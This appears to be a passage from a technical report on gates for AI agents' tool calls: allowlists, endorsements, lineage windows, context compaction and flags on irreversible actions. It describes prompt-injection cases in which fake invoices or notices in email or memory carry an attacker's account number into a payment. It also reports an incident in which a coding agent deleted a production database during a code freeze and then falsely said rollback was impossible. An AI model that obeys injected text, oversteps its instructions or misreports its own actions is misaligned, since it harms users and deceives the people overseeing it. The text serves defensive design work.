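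To get enough examples, Sequeira and Iqbal had a language model invent tasks for seven agents that did banking, travel, shopping and similar work. They collected 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 runs in which an attack succeeded, then replayed the recorded calls through the gate. The gate allowed an average of 96.4% of the harmless runs and stopped an average of 96.8% of the attacks across the agents.

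These figures are weak evidence about the allowlist, which settled only 0.8% of the decisions. The classifier settled 96.1% and the judge 3.1%. When a rule-based classifier replaced the trained one, the allowlist settled 15.0% and the judge 31.0%, but the share of harmless runs that got through fell to 89.3%.

The email payment would be a difficult case for Agent-Sentry. The judge checks the retrieved text for commands and claims of authority, and a plain statement of a new account number contains neither. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice. Agent-Sentry also traces values only within the current run, so it would trace the account number from the three-week-old note back only to the tool that reads the assistant's memory. If the operator had classed that tool as trusted, the formula would approve the fraudster's account number without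 running the judge.

A learned list can also end up permitting fraud, because if one fraudulent payment gets through and the system learns from it, the account number goes on the list. The researchers knew which runs were harmless because they controlled where the attacks were, but a company knows only that nobody has complained yet. New account numbers should therefore stay off the list until somebody has checked the payment against the supplier's own statement.

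### Extending the list by endorsement

Endorsement can add items to the list one at a time. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases a memory system on this idea, trusting only what the user has typed or confirmed. The planning model can't read any other outside content. Instead, it receives a handle, which hides the content like a variable in FIDES, and can pass that handle to a tool. Before the tool runs, the gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the original instruction.

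If the user accepts, PerMIT makes a trusted copy of the value for that tool and leaves the original untrusted. The assistant can reuse the copy without asking again. Jiang and colleagues prove that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool, a property they call Action Integrity. They verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes the user means every acceptance, and it can't show that the account belongs to the supplier.

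A confirmation covers one value and one tool, but not the value's position in the call, its purpose or the other values that go with it. If the user confirms 4200 as an invoice reference for the payment tool, the rule also accepts 4200 as an amount. Similarly, an account confirmed for one supplier could receive another supplier's money. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can combine separately approved values without a joint review. For payments, the user should confirm the supplier and the account number as a pair.

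Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants text in an agent's memory and uses it for an attack in a later session. With a language model making the confirmation decisions, no attack succeeded on any of the four agent models. But even a gate that accepted everything let through no more than 10% of attacks, so the reviewer had little to catch. The loss of useful work was clearer, with usefulness scores of 86 to 96 out of 100 when decisions were perfect and 50 to 80 when the small model Qwen-3.5-4B made them.

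PerMIT also lets users share endorsements. An item becomes available to everybody once N different people or agents have endorsed it for the same tool. This would suit a fact that many companies need, such as an electricity supplier's account number. Suppose an attacker controls f of the identities, and each honest reviewer spots a bad item with a probability of at least q. The probability that the item collects N endorsements without a rejection is then at most

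(1 − q)^(N − f)

With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.8, this is about 1 in 78,000. A rejection stops the item and sends it to a panel of 31, which can clear it with 20 votes or remove it with 12. The panel can also make mistakes, which adds to the total risk.

The formula holds only if each reviewer is just as likely to spot the problem after others have missed it. A convincing forged letter could fool all seven honest reviewers, and the probability would then be 1 in 5. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the risk also rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. With sharing, each user in a simulated community of 120 had to approve 38% fewer items than when working alone.

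### Safe arguments in the wrong call

Argument-level rules check what a payment contains, but not why the assistant proposed it. Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay a supplier's invoices when they are overdue. An email says "invoice overdue", so the assistant pays. If the email had said "already settled", the assistant would have done nothing. The payee, account number and amount come from confirmed records, but whether the assistant pays depends on untrusted text.

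Jiang and colleagues distinguish this kind of influence from authority over values, and Action Integrity doesn't cover it. They prove a second property for it, called Reasoning Integrity. It compares two runs with the same user input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted text. Let D be everything the gate displays in a run, including the decisions made there, and let B be the agent's behaviour. Then

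D₁ = D₂ ⟹ B₁ = B₂

The email can therefore change what the assistant does only by changing something the gate displays. The planning model can't read "invoice overdue" until a reviewer has seen and released that text.

This doesn't make the sentence true, and a reviewer who releases it may still cause a payment that isn't due. The reviewer also has to look at every piece of outside text that the assistant's plans depend on, which for a busy mailbox could take longer than paying the invoices by hand.

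### Separate authority for the call

CXI takes a different approach. It lets the model read the email, but requires separate authority for three parts of the action:

- **Fields:** Each protected argument must pass the combined rule described above.
- **Effects:** If the tool interprets an argument, trusted code must approve what the tool will do with it. For example, a file of twenty bank transfers is a single argument, but the gate has to check all twenty transfers.
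- **Invocation:** The call itself needs a permit that names the operation and limits when and how often it may run.

The gate ties all three to one exact description of the action, so the assistant can't use the permit for one payment to make another. A ledger marks the permit as used before the tool runs.

This works well against repeated payments. Suppose someone sends an email falsely claiming that last week's payment failed and asking the assistant to send it again. Every argument in the payment call comes from a confirmed record, but the assistant has already used the permit for that invoice, so the gate blocks the payment.

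The result for the overdue invoice depends on who can confirm that it is overdue. Santos-Grueiro allows untrusted text to influence a call only through a typed release for that purpose. If the company's accounts contain the due date and the unpaid balance, ordinary code can check both and issue the permit, regardless of the email's wording. If the due date appears only in the email, the code can check that it is a valid date but not that it is correct.

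CXI also needs a record of everything that might have influenced the call. If the model read the email before it proposed the payment, the email might have prompted it. A cautious record must therefore include the email, and the gate refuses the payment unless a typed release covers that influence. This is label creep again, in the decision to act rather than in the arguments. To avoid it, the component that decides to pay must not read the email, which is close to PerMIT's solution.

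Santos-Grueiro used 20 attacks and six legitimate cases to test how much each check contributes. A gate that approximated argument-level rules rejected 12 of the attacks. A gate with a ledger for calls but no checks on fields rejected eight. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate cases. The attacks targeted specific weaknesses, so the test shows that the checks catch different failures, but not how common those failures are.

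In another test, four openly available models wrote 240 actions for tasks that included attacks. They proposed 45 unauthorised arguments and 16 unauthorised calls, and CXI let none of them run. Unauthorised calls were frequent enough in this test to need their own check.

The effect on useful work is harder to judge. In 231 of 400 coding runs with CXI, the agents completed the task safely. Of the other runs, 73 produced output that the software couldn't read, 61 lacked authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran but didn't complete the task. These figures don't show how many tasks the agents would have completed without the gate.

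CXI also can't help when untrusted text prevents a call. If a false email says "already settled", the assistant proposes no payment, and the gate has nothing to check. Models can also fail to act without an attack. In the test with 240 actions, one model made no call in any of its 20 legitimate cases. The company therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's proposals, such as a daily program that compares the invoices due with the payments made.

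## Matching the allowlist window to the lineage kept

An allowlist that requires a trusted source works only if the gate reads far enough back to find one. If the gate's window of w steps is shorter than the h steps the system stores, the gate can deny a legitimate action while the evidence for it is still in storage, and legitimate work stays blocked if such denials persist.

### How a short window stops a legitimate payment

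Suppose the system stores eight steps of lineage, nearest first, and the gate reads the first three. The gate allows a payment if it finds at least one trusted ancestor. The user confirms a supplier record in January, the assistant uses that record to pay the supplier's monthly fee, and a consolidation process rewrites the assistant's memory once a month.

1. In January, the user's confirmation is two steps back from the payment, behind the supplier record. The gate finds it and allows the payment.
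2. The first consolidation turns the record into a summary, so the confirmation is now three steps back. The gate still finds it.
3. The second consolidation moves the confirmation to the fourth step. The gate reads two summaries and the record, finds no trusted source and denies the payment.
4. The confirmation stays in storage until the seventh consolidation moves it past the eighth step. After that, no window is long enough to find it.

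For five months, the system denies a payment while it still holds the evidence to allow it, and nothing about the supplier has changed.

Let d be the number of steps from an action to its nearest trusted ancestor. The gate wrongly denies the action when w < d ≤ h. If trusted roots occur equally often at every distance from 1 to h, the share of legitimate actions it denies is

(h − w)/h = (8 − 3)/8 = 5/8.

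That share depends heavily on how common each distance is. The last column of this table assumes each distance is half as common as the one before it.

| Window | Denied, all distances equally common | Denied, each distance half as common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 87.5% | 49.8% |
| 3 steps | 62.5% | 12.2% |
| 5 steps | 37.5% | 2.7% |
| 8 steps | 0% | 0% |

A payment may need separate trusted roots for the payee and the account number. If their distances were independent and evenly spread, a three-step window would allow only 3/8 × 3/8, or 14%, of legitimate payments. But both values often come from the same supplier record, in which case requiring the second root blocks no additional payments.

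Some gates may limit the number of items they read instead of the number of steps. With eight parents per item, the second step back can contain 64 ancestors, so a limit of 50 items ends the search partway through that step. An attacker could fill the assistant's context with irrelevant emails so that the gate reaches its limit before reading the user's confirmation.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often a short lineage window causes an allowlist to block an agent's legitimate actions. Such blocking follows from the allowlist rule itself, but the percentages above depend on assumed distances to the nearest trusted root. A builder can measure the real distances by counting the steps to that root in a sample of legitimate actions.

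### The same window makes other rules too lenient

Whether a short window denies too much or allows too much depends on what the gate is looking for.

| Rule | What the gate may miss beyond the window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist, one trusted ancestor needed | The trusted ancestor | False denial |
| Allowlist, every ancestor must be trusted | An untrusted ancestor | False allowance |
| Blocklist | A listed ancestor | False allowance |

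If blocked sources occur equally often at distances 1 to 8, a blocklist with a three-step window misses five out of eight of them. The "every ancestor" allowlist rule also misses sources outside the window. If the user's request is one step back from a payment and the fraudster's email is four steps back, the gate checks only the request, which is on the allowlist, and allows the payment.

Widening the window therefore makes the first rule more permissive and the other two stricter. A gate that combines these rules, such as one that requires a trusted source for the account number and also forbids any email from influencing it, can wrongly block some actions and wrongly allow others when the window is too short.

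The gate can avoid some of these mistakes by recording why its search stopped. It may have found that no trusted ancestor exists, or it may have found none within three steps while more lineage remains in storage. In the second case, it should read further before it decides.

### What a limited history cannot distinguish

Two payments can have the same last three steps even though the fourth ancestor is the user's confirmation in one and a fraudster's email in the other. A gate that reads only those three steps receives identical information about both, so whatever its rules, it will either block the legitimate payment or allow the fraudulent one.

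Fong (2004) studied this kind of limit in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, classifying security policies by the information a monitor needs to enforce them. His "shallow" history is the unordered set of every access the monitor has granted, not a record of the last few steps.

That set is enough for several well-known policies, including the Chinese Wall and Biba's low-water mark policy. The Chinese Wall stops a consultant from seeing the files of two competing clients. The monitor must record which clients' files the consultant has opened, but not the order. A monitor that recorded only the last three files would fail, because the consultant could open one client's file, then three harmless ones, and then the competitor's.

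Fong proved that a monitor that records only the set of past events can't enforce some policies. Suppose a policy permits only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. Only c may follow ab, and only d may follow ba, but the monitor records {a, b} in both cases, so it can't tell which event to allow. For the same reason, a list of original sources can't show whether a confirmation came before or after a change.

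A three-step window keeps the order of recent events but drops everything older. A set keeps old events without their order, which makes it better for establishing that a trusted source exists. The gate also requires some record of order to establish that the user confirmed the latest version of a value.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe a similar choice in Java and Microsoft's .NET. Both platforms check the permissions of the code on the call stack, which lists the calls still in progress. Unauthorised code that has finished is no longer on the stack, but it may have influenced what happens next. Checking the whole history takes that code into account, but may also stop authorised code.

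### When allowlist entries expire

A window can also limit how long an approval lasts. An operator might let each allowlist entry expire after 90 days so that nobody relies on old approvals indefinitely. Once an entry expires, the ancestor it approved stays in the lineage, but the gate treats that ancestor as unapproved.

Under the "every ancestor" rule, one expired entry is enough to stop the action. If each of n ancestors has an independent probability e of having expired, the share of actions that pass is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 10%, this gives:

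| Ancestors | Actions that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

The operator would have to keep each ancestor's chance of expiry below 0.26% for 95% of actions with 20 ancestors to pass. An agent that frequently consolidates its memory will collect more ancestors and fail the gate more often, even if every source is genuine.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the user confirmed all the suppliers on one afternoon and every entry lasts 90 days, the entries expire together, so the gate works normally for three months and then denies everything on the same day.

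A rule that requires only one trusted ancestor is less sensitive to expiry, because any unexpired entry satisfies it. But when the gate checks each argument separately, only one ancestor may contain the account number. If that ancestor's entry has a 10% chance of having expired, the gate denies 10% of payments, regardless of how many other trusted ancestors there are.

The operator also has to decide when an entry must be valid. Suppose the user confirms a bank account on 10 January, and the approval lasts 90 days. The assistant copies the account into a summary in February and uses the summary for a payment in May. The approval was valid when the assistant wrote the summary but not when it proposed the payment. Because a bank account can change, the gate should require an approval that is valid at the time of payment. For a fact about the past, such as an invoice date, the approval only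 needs to have been valid when the assistant recorded the fact.

An expired allowlist entry means that nobody has checked the source recently, so the gate can request a new check. The gate should deny the action if the entry was revoked, because revocation means that somebody found a problem.

### How starvation becomes permanent

Some operators may prefer to renew an entry whenever an action that relies on it succeeds, so that active suppliers stay approved and unused entries expire. This policy can permanently lock out a legitimate supplier.

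Suppose an entry lasts 45 days and each completed payment renews it. Monthly payments keep it valid. Then the supplier waives the April fee, so no payment falls between 1 March and 1 May. The entry expires on 15 April, and the gate denies the May payment. A denied payment doesn't renew the entry, so the gate also denies the June payment and every later one until someone restores the entry.

Even a small monthly chance of such a gap becomes a large risk over time. If 2% of months contain a gap longer than the entry's lifetime, the probability that a supplier is locked out within n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 22% for one year and 52% for three. A bank outage or a false denial by another gate can have the same effect as a missed invoice.

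AgentCap's falling trust score also produced repeated denials, but the agent could recover by completing enough other actions. Here, only the blocked action can renew the entry. Renewal by use is also weak against fraud, because if a fraudster's account gets onto the list and receives a payment every month, its entry never expires.

An allowlist window measured in steps can cause permanent starvation even if confirmations have no expiry date. Each consolidation moves the user's confirmation of the account further back in the lineage, and only a new confirmation from the user brings it closer.

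### Evidence from software packages

A similar rule has been measured in software supply chains. JavaScript developers download shared code, called packages, from the npm registry, often with a tool called pnpm. A release of a package can carry provenance, here a signed record of the automated process that built it. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of origin. The rule is meant to catch malicious releases that attackers publish by hand using a developer's stolen login.

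Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, ran pnpm with this rule on the latest versions of 1,997 packages. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Most of the blocked packages were legitimate releases that developers had published by hand for older versions of their software.

One security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. The project had published the fix for its newer version 7 with provenance, and then a maintainer published the same fix for version 6 without provenance. Nobody has published another version 6 release since, so the refusal still affects every package that depends on 6.3.1. The effect resembles starvation, but it occurs because the rule keeps old evidence and requires new releases to match it.

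The rule therefore behaves like a blocklist, and keeping a longer history makes it stricter. Santos-Grueiro replayed it on 41 malicious releases from 12 documented attacks. It flagged 17 when it used each package's whole history and five when it compared each release only with the previous one. In an attack on the nx package, it flagged all eight malicious releases using the whole history, but only one using the previous release. The shorter comparison can miss later releases because, once one release lacks provenance, the next no longer looks weaker than its predecessor.

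These counts assume that the malicious releases carried no evidence, which Santos-Grueiro inferred for some of them. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases through by adding evidence of their own.

A narrower history would have reduced the false denials but caught fewer malicious releases. Comparing each release only with earlier releases of the same major version allowed semver 6.3.1 and would still have blocked at least two popular and 31 recently updated packages. It flagged only 14 of the malicious releases. For example, it missed axios 0.30.4, which an attacker published from the maintainer's account, because the genuine version 0.30.3 had the same account name and also lacked provenance.

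The study also found that people had set two time limits without comparing them. The cooldown holds back releases younger than a set age, and the age cutoff exempts releases older than a set age from the evidence check. If the cooldown is seven days and the cutoff is one day, pnpm checks only releases less than a day old, which the cooldown already holds back. Of the 588 code repositories that used the rule and set both limits, 157 had a cutoff no longer than the cooldown. In these, the rule had almost nothing to check except packages that the developers had exempted from the cooldown.

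This mistake causes false allowances rather than starvation, but it shows how easily two settings that are reasonable separately can stop each other from working. It was present in more than a quarter of these repositories.

### Signs of starvation in the log

When a gate receives too little lineage for its allowlist window, it produces denials that look like correct ones. The problem is rarely visible in a single log entry, but it is visible in the pattern across many entries.

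| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few denials up to a certain lineage length, and nearly all beyond it | The window in steps is too short | Repeat the decisions with w = h |
| Denials rise with the age of the ancestors | Entries are expiring | Repeat the decisions without expiry dates |
| Most denials give one reason, such as "no trusted source" | The gate doesn't distinguish missing evidence from unread evidence | Record where each search stopped |
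| Many suppliers fail from the same day | A change in retention, consolidation or expiry | Compare the date with recent configuration changes |

To find which setting to change, the operator should rerun past decisions without executing the payments. If a denial disappears when the gate reads all eight steps, the window was too short. If the denial remains and the lineage was cut off, the system has deleted the evidence and a longer window won't help.

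The last pattern can also indicate an attack, because a fraudster may send many emails at once. Starvation usually affects values the gate has accepted before, such as last month's supplier, account and amount, whereas a payment attack normally introduces a new value.

A change in the consolidation schedule is easy to overlook because it doesn't alter the gate's settings. With a window of eight steps, the supplier's payments fail after seven months under monthly consolidation, but after only seven weeks if the operator switches to weekly consolidation.

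### Widening the window

The simplest repair is to let the gate read everything the system stores. If D is the longest distance to a trusted root in any legitimate action, the settings should satisfy

D ≤ w ≤ h.

A window longer than h adds nothing. If D is greater than h, the builder has to store more lineage or bring the trusted root closer.

Widening the window is risky when the rule requires only one trusted ancestor, because the gate may find one unrelated to the payment. Suppose each step back in a fraudulent lineage has a 10% chance of containing a trusted but irrelevant item, such as a confirmed postal address. The chance of finding at least one is 27% with a three-step window and 57% with an eight-step window. Checking each argument separately avoids this risk.

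A wider window also won't help if the gate multiplies trust scores along the lineage, since the score may fall below the threshold before the search reaches the root.

### Carrying the trusted root forward

A short window is enough if every record carries its original sources, because the gate can then find the user's confirmation in one lookup, however many times the assistant has rewritten the record.

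Security monitors in operating systems use the same idea. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor inside the Linux kernel that keeps one bit for each past condition its policy refers to, so this part of its memory does not grow with the number of events.

*TOMOYO Linux* (2026) keeps the names of all the programs that led to the current one. An administrator can therefore give a user full access after a login at the machine itself but allow only certain programs after a remote login. The type of login shows only near the start of the chain, so a short window would miss it.

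A single bit meaning "has a trusted ancestor" would not be enough for an agent. If the assistant combines a confirmed account and the fraudster's email in a summary, the summary inherits the bit, and the fraudster's number looks approved. The record must also include the untrusted sources, preferably with a separate list of sources for each value. The trust levels that Ouyang and Hou store with each entry also make a window unnecessary, but a level alone doesn't show who approved the account.

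Fong gives a test for whether a shortened history is usable. Let α(u) be what the monitor remembers of a history u. For any two histories u and v and any next event a, it must be true that

α(u) = α(v) ⟹ α(ua) = α(va).

The monitor must be able to update its memory using only its current contents and the new event. A complete set of sources meets this requirement, because the software can combine the parents' sets whenever it creates a new item. Keeping only the nearest trusted source does not, because if the team revokes that source, the gate has no record of whether the item had another.

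Fong also describes monitors that deliberately forget some events. A set doesn't record the order of events, and a gate could use a similar rule to compensate. When a value changes, the software would remove the old value's confirmation from the new value's set. When ordinary code copies a value unchanged, the software would keep the confirmation.

### Keeping the user's requests through compaction

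Lineage can also become unreadable within a single session. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent's software replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary, which is called compaction. Some gates rely on those earlier messages. Progent, for example, derives a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's latest message before any tool runs, so its window is one message.

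*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every one, the summary took the place of the latest user message. A gate that reads that position would treat the model's summary of the conversation as the user's own words.

This can lead the gate to allow an action because of data an attacker supplied. In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number, then asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice and put their own account number in it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and in 59% of cases when a stronger model derived the policy. A policy derived from the user's own messages would not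 have allowed the payment in any case.

Better summaries can't solve this completely. Let p_L be the probability that the gate accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Fei and colleagues prove that for any gate that sees only text,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how different the two kinds of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker's record follows the same format and range of values as a genuine one, the distance is zero, and the gate accepts both equally often.

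Their solution gives the agent and the gate different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the gate receives every user message in full:

1. When a message arrives, trusted software adds a cryptographic tag that covers the exact text, its source, the session and the message's number.
2. At compaction, the software copies all the tagged messages word for word and adds a second tag for the complete list in order.
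3. Before it derives a new policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages.
4. If any check fails, the gate permits no tool calls.

The count matters because a missing message can be a cancellation. If the user asked for a payment and later withdrew the request, a gate that saw only the first message would still allow the payment. Fei and colleagues removed the count from their design and tried two attacks that left out messages. Both worked in all 76 test conversations, and neither worked with the count in place.

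In 40 AgentDojo episodes with attacks, seven harmful actions succeeded when the gate read the compaction summary. None succeeded when the gate read the user's original messages and only the agent read the summary. When the agent also worked from the user's messages, it completed 26 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. One attack succeeded in that setting, but it had also succeeded without compaction. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the task counts may not apply to current models. The checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request.

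With this design, an attacker who can damage the stored messages can stop all work, but can't change what the gate permits. The design also covers only what the user stated, so if the user asks the agent to pay the account on an invoice, the gate still needs evidence about the invoice.

The same paper comes closest to measuring starvation in agents. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when Progent fixed the policy at the first request. Deriving a new policy for each request raised this to 41. The fixed policy missed evidence that came after the first request, whereas a short lineage window misses older evidence. In both cases, the user had given permission, but it was not in the gate's input.

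### New endorsements, renewals and holds

If the system can't carry sources forward, the user can re-endorse important values at regular checkpoints, which brings the trusted root close to the payment again. With monthly consolidation, the user would have to confirm each supplier every two months for a three-step window, or every seven months for an eight-step window. A company with 200 suppliers would need 100 confirmations a month with the three-step window and about 29 with the eight-step window.

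Frequent confirmations encourage people to approve without checking. A fraudster who changes an account number just before a checkpoint could then get the user to approve the new one. The confirmation screen should show the value the user last confirmed, the current value and the source of any difference.

Software developers use the same repair. After pnpm blocked a security fix that the uuid project had published by hand, the project released it again five days later through its automated process, and pnpm accepted it.

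Entries that expire need a renewal process that doesn't depend on completed actions. Two weeks before an entry runs out, the system could prompt the person responsible for that supplier to check it. If nobody replies, the entry should expire. Automatic renewal on a schedule would prevent starvation but make the expiry date meaningless.

Holding an action instead of denying it gives a person a chance to find evidence that wasn't available to the gate. But it is a poor substitute for fixing the window, because starvation produces so many holds. If a company makes 200 legitimate payments a month and the gate fails to find a trusted root for five in eight, someone has to review 125 payments, and a tired reviewer will start approving everything.

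Delay alone can sometimes help. In the package study, a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because the registries usually removed them within hours. Public packages have many users who might notice an attack, but nobody outside the company sees a fraudster's email to the accounts assistant, so waiting helps there only if someone investigates during the delay.

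People tired of false denials also create exceptions, which can be too broad. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 repositories using pnpm's rule. Of these, 37.1% exempted at least one release, and 290 exempted whole packages. Exempting all of axios to install the genuine version 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. For the same reason, an exception for a payment should name one supplier and one account number, and have an end date.

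For most payment systems, carrying the sources forward is the best of these repairs, because the gate no longer depends on the number of rewrites. The software should also check its settings whenever it starts and report an error if the window is shorter than the longest legitimate distance to a trusted root, or if entries expire sooner than the longest normal gap between payments.

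## Flagging irreversible actions

An irreversible-action flag depends only on what a call does, so it still works when the lineage is missing or wrong. The hard part is deciding which calls to flag.

### Who can undo it, at what cost, and until when

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) calls an action reversible if the runtime can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help, and irreversible otherwise. By this definition, sending an email is irreversible even if the recipient would agree to delete it, because the sender's system can't delete the recipient's copy.

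Builders also need to know what an undo costs and how long it remains possible.

| Action | Who can undo it | What it costs | Until when | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank before sending; afterwards, usually only with the other side's cooperation | Staff time, and perhaps the whole amount | Often until the recipient moves the money | Yes |
| Permanent deletion | Whoever holds a backup | Time to restore it, plus any work done since the backup | Until the backup expires | Yes, unless a tested backup exists |
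| Email or public post | Nobody, once someone has read it | A correction or an apology | Until delivery | Yes |
| Configuration change | The operator | Little for the setting itself | Until someone uses or exploits the new setting | Depends on the setting |
| File edit under version control | The agent's own software | Almost nothing | While the history exists | No, if the earlier version is saved |

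Restoring a configuration setting may not undo the effects of changing it. If an agent opens a database to the internet for an hour, closing it again doesn't delete any copies of the data that strangers made.

Version control also may not fully undo an agent's damage. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five scripted failures in which an agent damaged a workspace, then tried to restore it and resume the task. Git's `restore` or `reset` command left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't resume in any of 15 trials. Also removing the files that Git doesn't track let the task resume in 12 of 15. The remaining failures involved changed file permissions.

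An undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let H be the harm if nobody undoes the action, C the cost that remains after a successful undo, and r the probability that the undo succeeds. The expected harm is then

H′ = rC + (1 − r)H.

If a bank could recall 30% of fraudulent transfers at a cost of €50 each, a €10,000 fraud would have an expected harm (H′) of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10,000 = €7,015. If nobody noticed the fraud for three weeks, the chance of recall (r) would probably be close to zero. Builders can use H′ in place of the full harm (H) when they derive a trust threshold from costs.

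### Flagging the call instead of the tool

The gate has to base its flag on a call's arguments and the current state of the system, because the same tool can delete a scratch file or a company's only backup. Flagging every call to the tool would force somebody to approve the removal of every scratch file, while never flagging it would let an agent delete the backup without a check.

For a deletion, the gate can skip the flag if ordinary code confirms that:

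- another copy exists,
- somebody has successfully restored data from that copy or one like it, and
- the agent can't delete that copy too.

Metere also makes the flag depend on how the runtime carries out the call. A file edit is reversible if it goes through a buffer that the runtime can roll back, but irreversible if it goes directly to a remote store.

Some designs still use a fixed label for each tool. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this misses changes over time in whether an action can be reversed. For example, a shop may be able to cancel a refund until it settles, but the refund tool has the same label before and after.

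### Who sets the flag

The operator's own software should set the flag rather than the model, because an injected instruction could cause the model to classify a deletion as harmless. The tool's supplier can provide useful information but may be careless or malicious.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool it offers. These were the hints and their defaults in March 2026:

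| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

By default, a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy data. But the specification doesn't guarantee that hints are accurate, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could describe a deletion tool as read-only. A gate can therefore let an untrusted hint add a flag, but should never let it remove one.

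None of the four hints means "irreversible". Sending an email destroys nothing, but the sender can't take it back. Moving a file to the trash removes it from its folder, but is easy to undo. The MCP Blog (2026) describes a proposed `reversibleHint` that would make this distinction. A Model Context Protocol interest group is also examining whether the current hints are adequate, with six proposals for changes. The project published a new revision of the protocol on 28 July 2026, so builders should check the hints and defaults in its schema before relying on them.

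An incident from July 2025 shows why the model's own assessment of whether an action is reversible isn't enough. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the production database of an app he was building, even though he had told it to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

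A flag on any call that deletes or overwrites production data would have applied here. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's context, whereas a gate would have held the command until he approved it. The agent was also wrong about whether the deletion was reversible. A gate should treat a deletion as irreversible unless someone has tested a way to restore the data.

### MemTX: holding calls while beliefs are uncommitted

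A flag identifies the calls to stop, but the gate still needs a reason to release them. MemTX looks at the state of the agent's memory. It is software between agents and the memory they share, and it treats writing something down and accepting it as true as separate steps. A new record is tentative, and MemTX commits it only if it passes four checks:

1. The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9.
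2. The record is valid at the current time.
3. It doesn't lose a conflict with a newer or more authoritative record.
4. None of its ancestors is awaiting revocation.

An agent works in transactions, and each transaction starts with a snapshot of the records the agent may see. When the agent calls an irreversible tool, the gate blocks the call in either of two situations:

- A tentative record exists outside the snapshot, including one the agent has just drafted.
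- The operator's software has classed the transaction as an external action, and the snapshot contains no "action-safe" record. A record becomes action-safe by passing the four checks in an external-action transaction.

The agent can't choose the transaction's class, so an attacker can't talk it into a weaker one.

Suppose the accounts assistant drafts a record of the fraudster's account number. The gate blocks the payment while the draft is tentative. When the assistant tries to commit the draft, MemTX finds the supplier's confirmed account, which has more authority, and rejects the new number. But if memory contains no confirmed account for that supplier, nothing conflicts with the new number, so the record can pass the checks and the payment can go ahead.

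Neither rule checks whether a record is relevant to the action. An unrelated draft can block a legitimate payment, and an unrelated action-safe record can satisfy the second rule. Li and colleagues saw the second problem in a scripted test, where unrelated records were enough to let the action run.

The main evaluation included 60 cases with corrupted memory and 30 ordinary ones. With MemTX, between 93.3% and 97.8% of legitimate actions went ahead, depending on which of five models ran the agent. The range across all nine systems tested was 91.1% to 97.8%. Some of those systems had no gate on actions, so the MemTX gate probably stopped few of the legitimate actions that didn't go ahead.

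In 24 further episodes about refunds, MemTX caused no harmful refunds with any model. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the next best system on the main test had tied with MemTX on that test but did harm in 25% of the refund episodes.

These results cover only the first rule. Li and colleagues tested the second separately and found that its effect depended on whether the memory was new or already contained action-safe records. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly on 56 harder cases.

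| Model | First rule only | Both rules, every task, new memory | Both rules, every task, mature memory | Both rules, only tasks that name an irreversible tool, new memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 60.7 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91.1 | 64.3 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9 | 62.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

When MemTX treated every task as an external action, it hid all records that weren't yet action-safe. In a new memory that meant every record, so legitimate work failed for lack of evidence, much as it does with a short allowlist window. Applying the strict setting only to tasks that named an irreversible tool prevented these failures for the three models. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, still lost six of the 56 cases.

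All nine systems failed on one group of cases with every model. In these cases, the agent copied private text into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the text came from, so MemTX had no parent record to check. A runtime that logs parents itself, as recommended earlier, would at least record that the private text was in the model's context.

### Cordon: staging effects until the lineage passes

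MemTX stops the call, whereas Cordon accepts it and delays the effect. Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. File changes go to a temporary copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if the changes were real.
2. Messages, network requests and other outside effects go to an outbox. Each entry records the destination, content, lineage and permission.
3. Cordon checks the lineage, permissions, file changes and outbox together.
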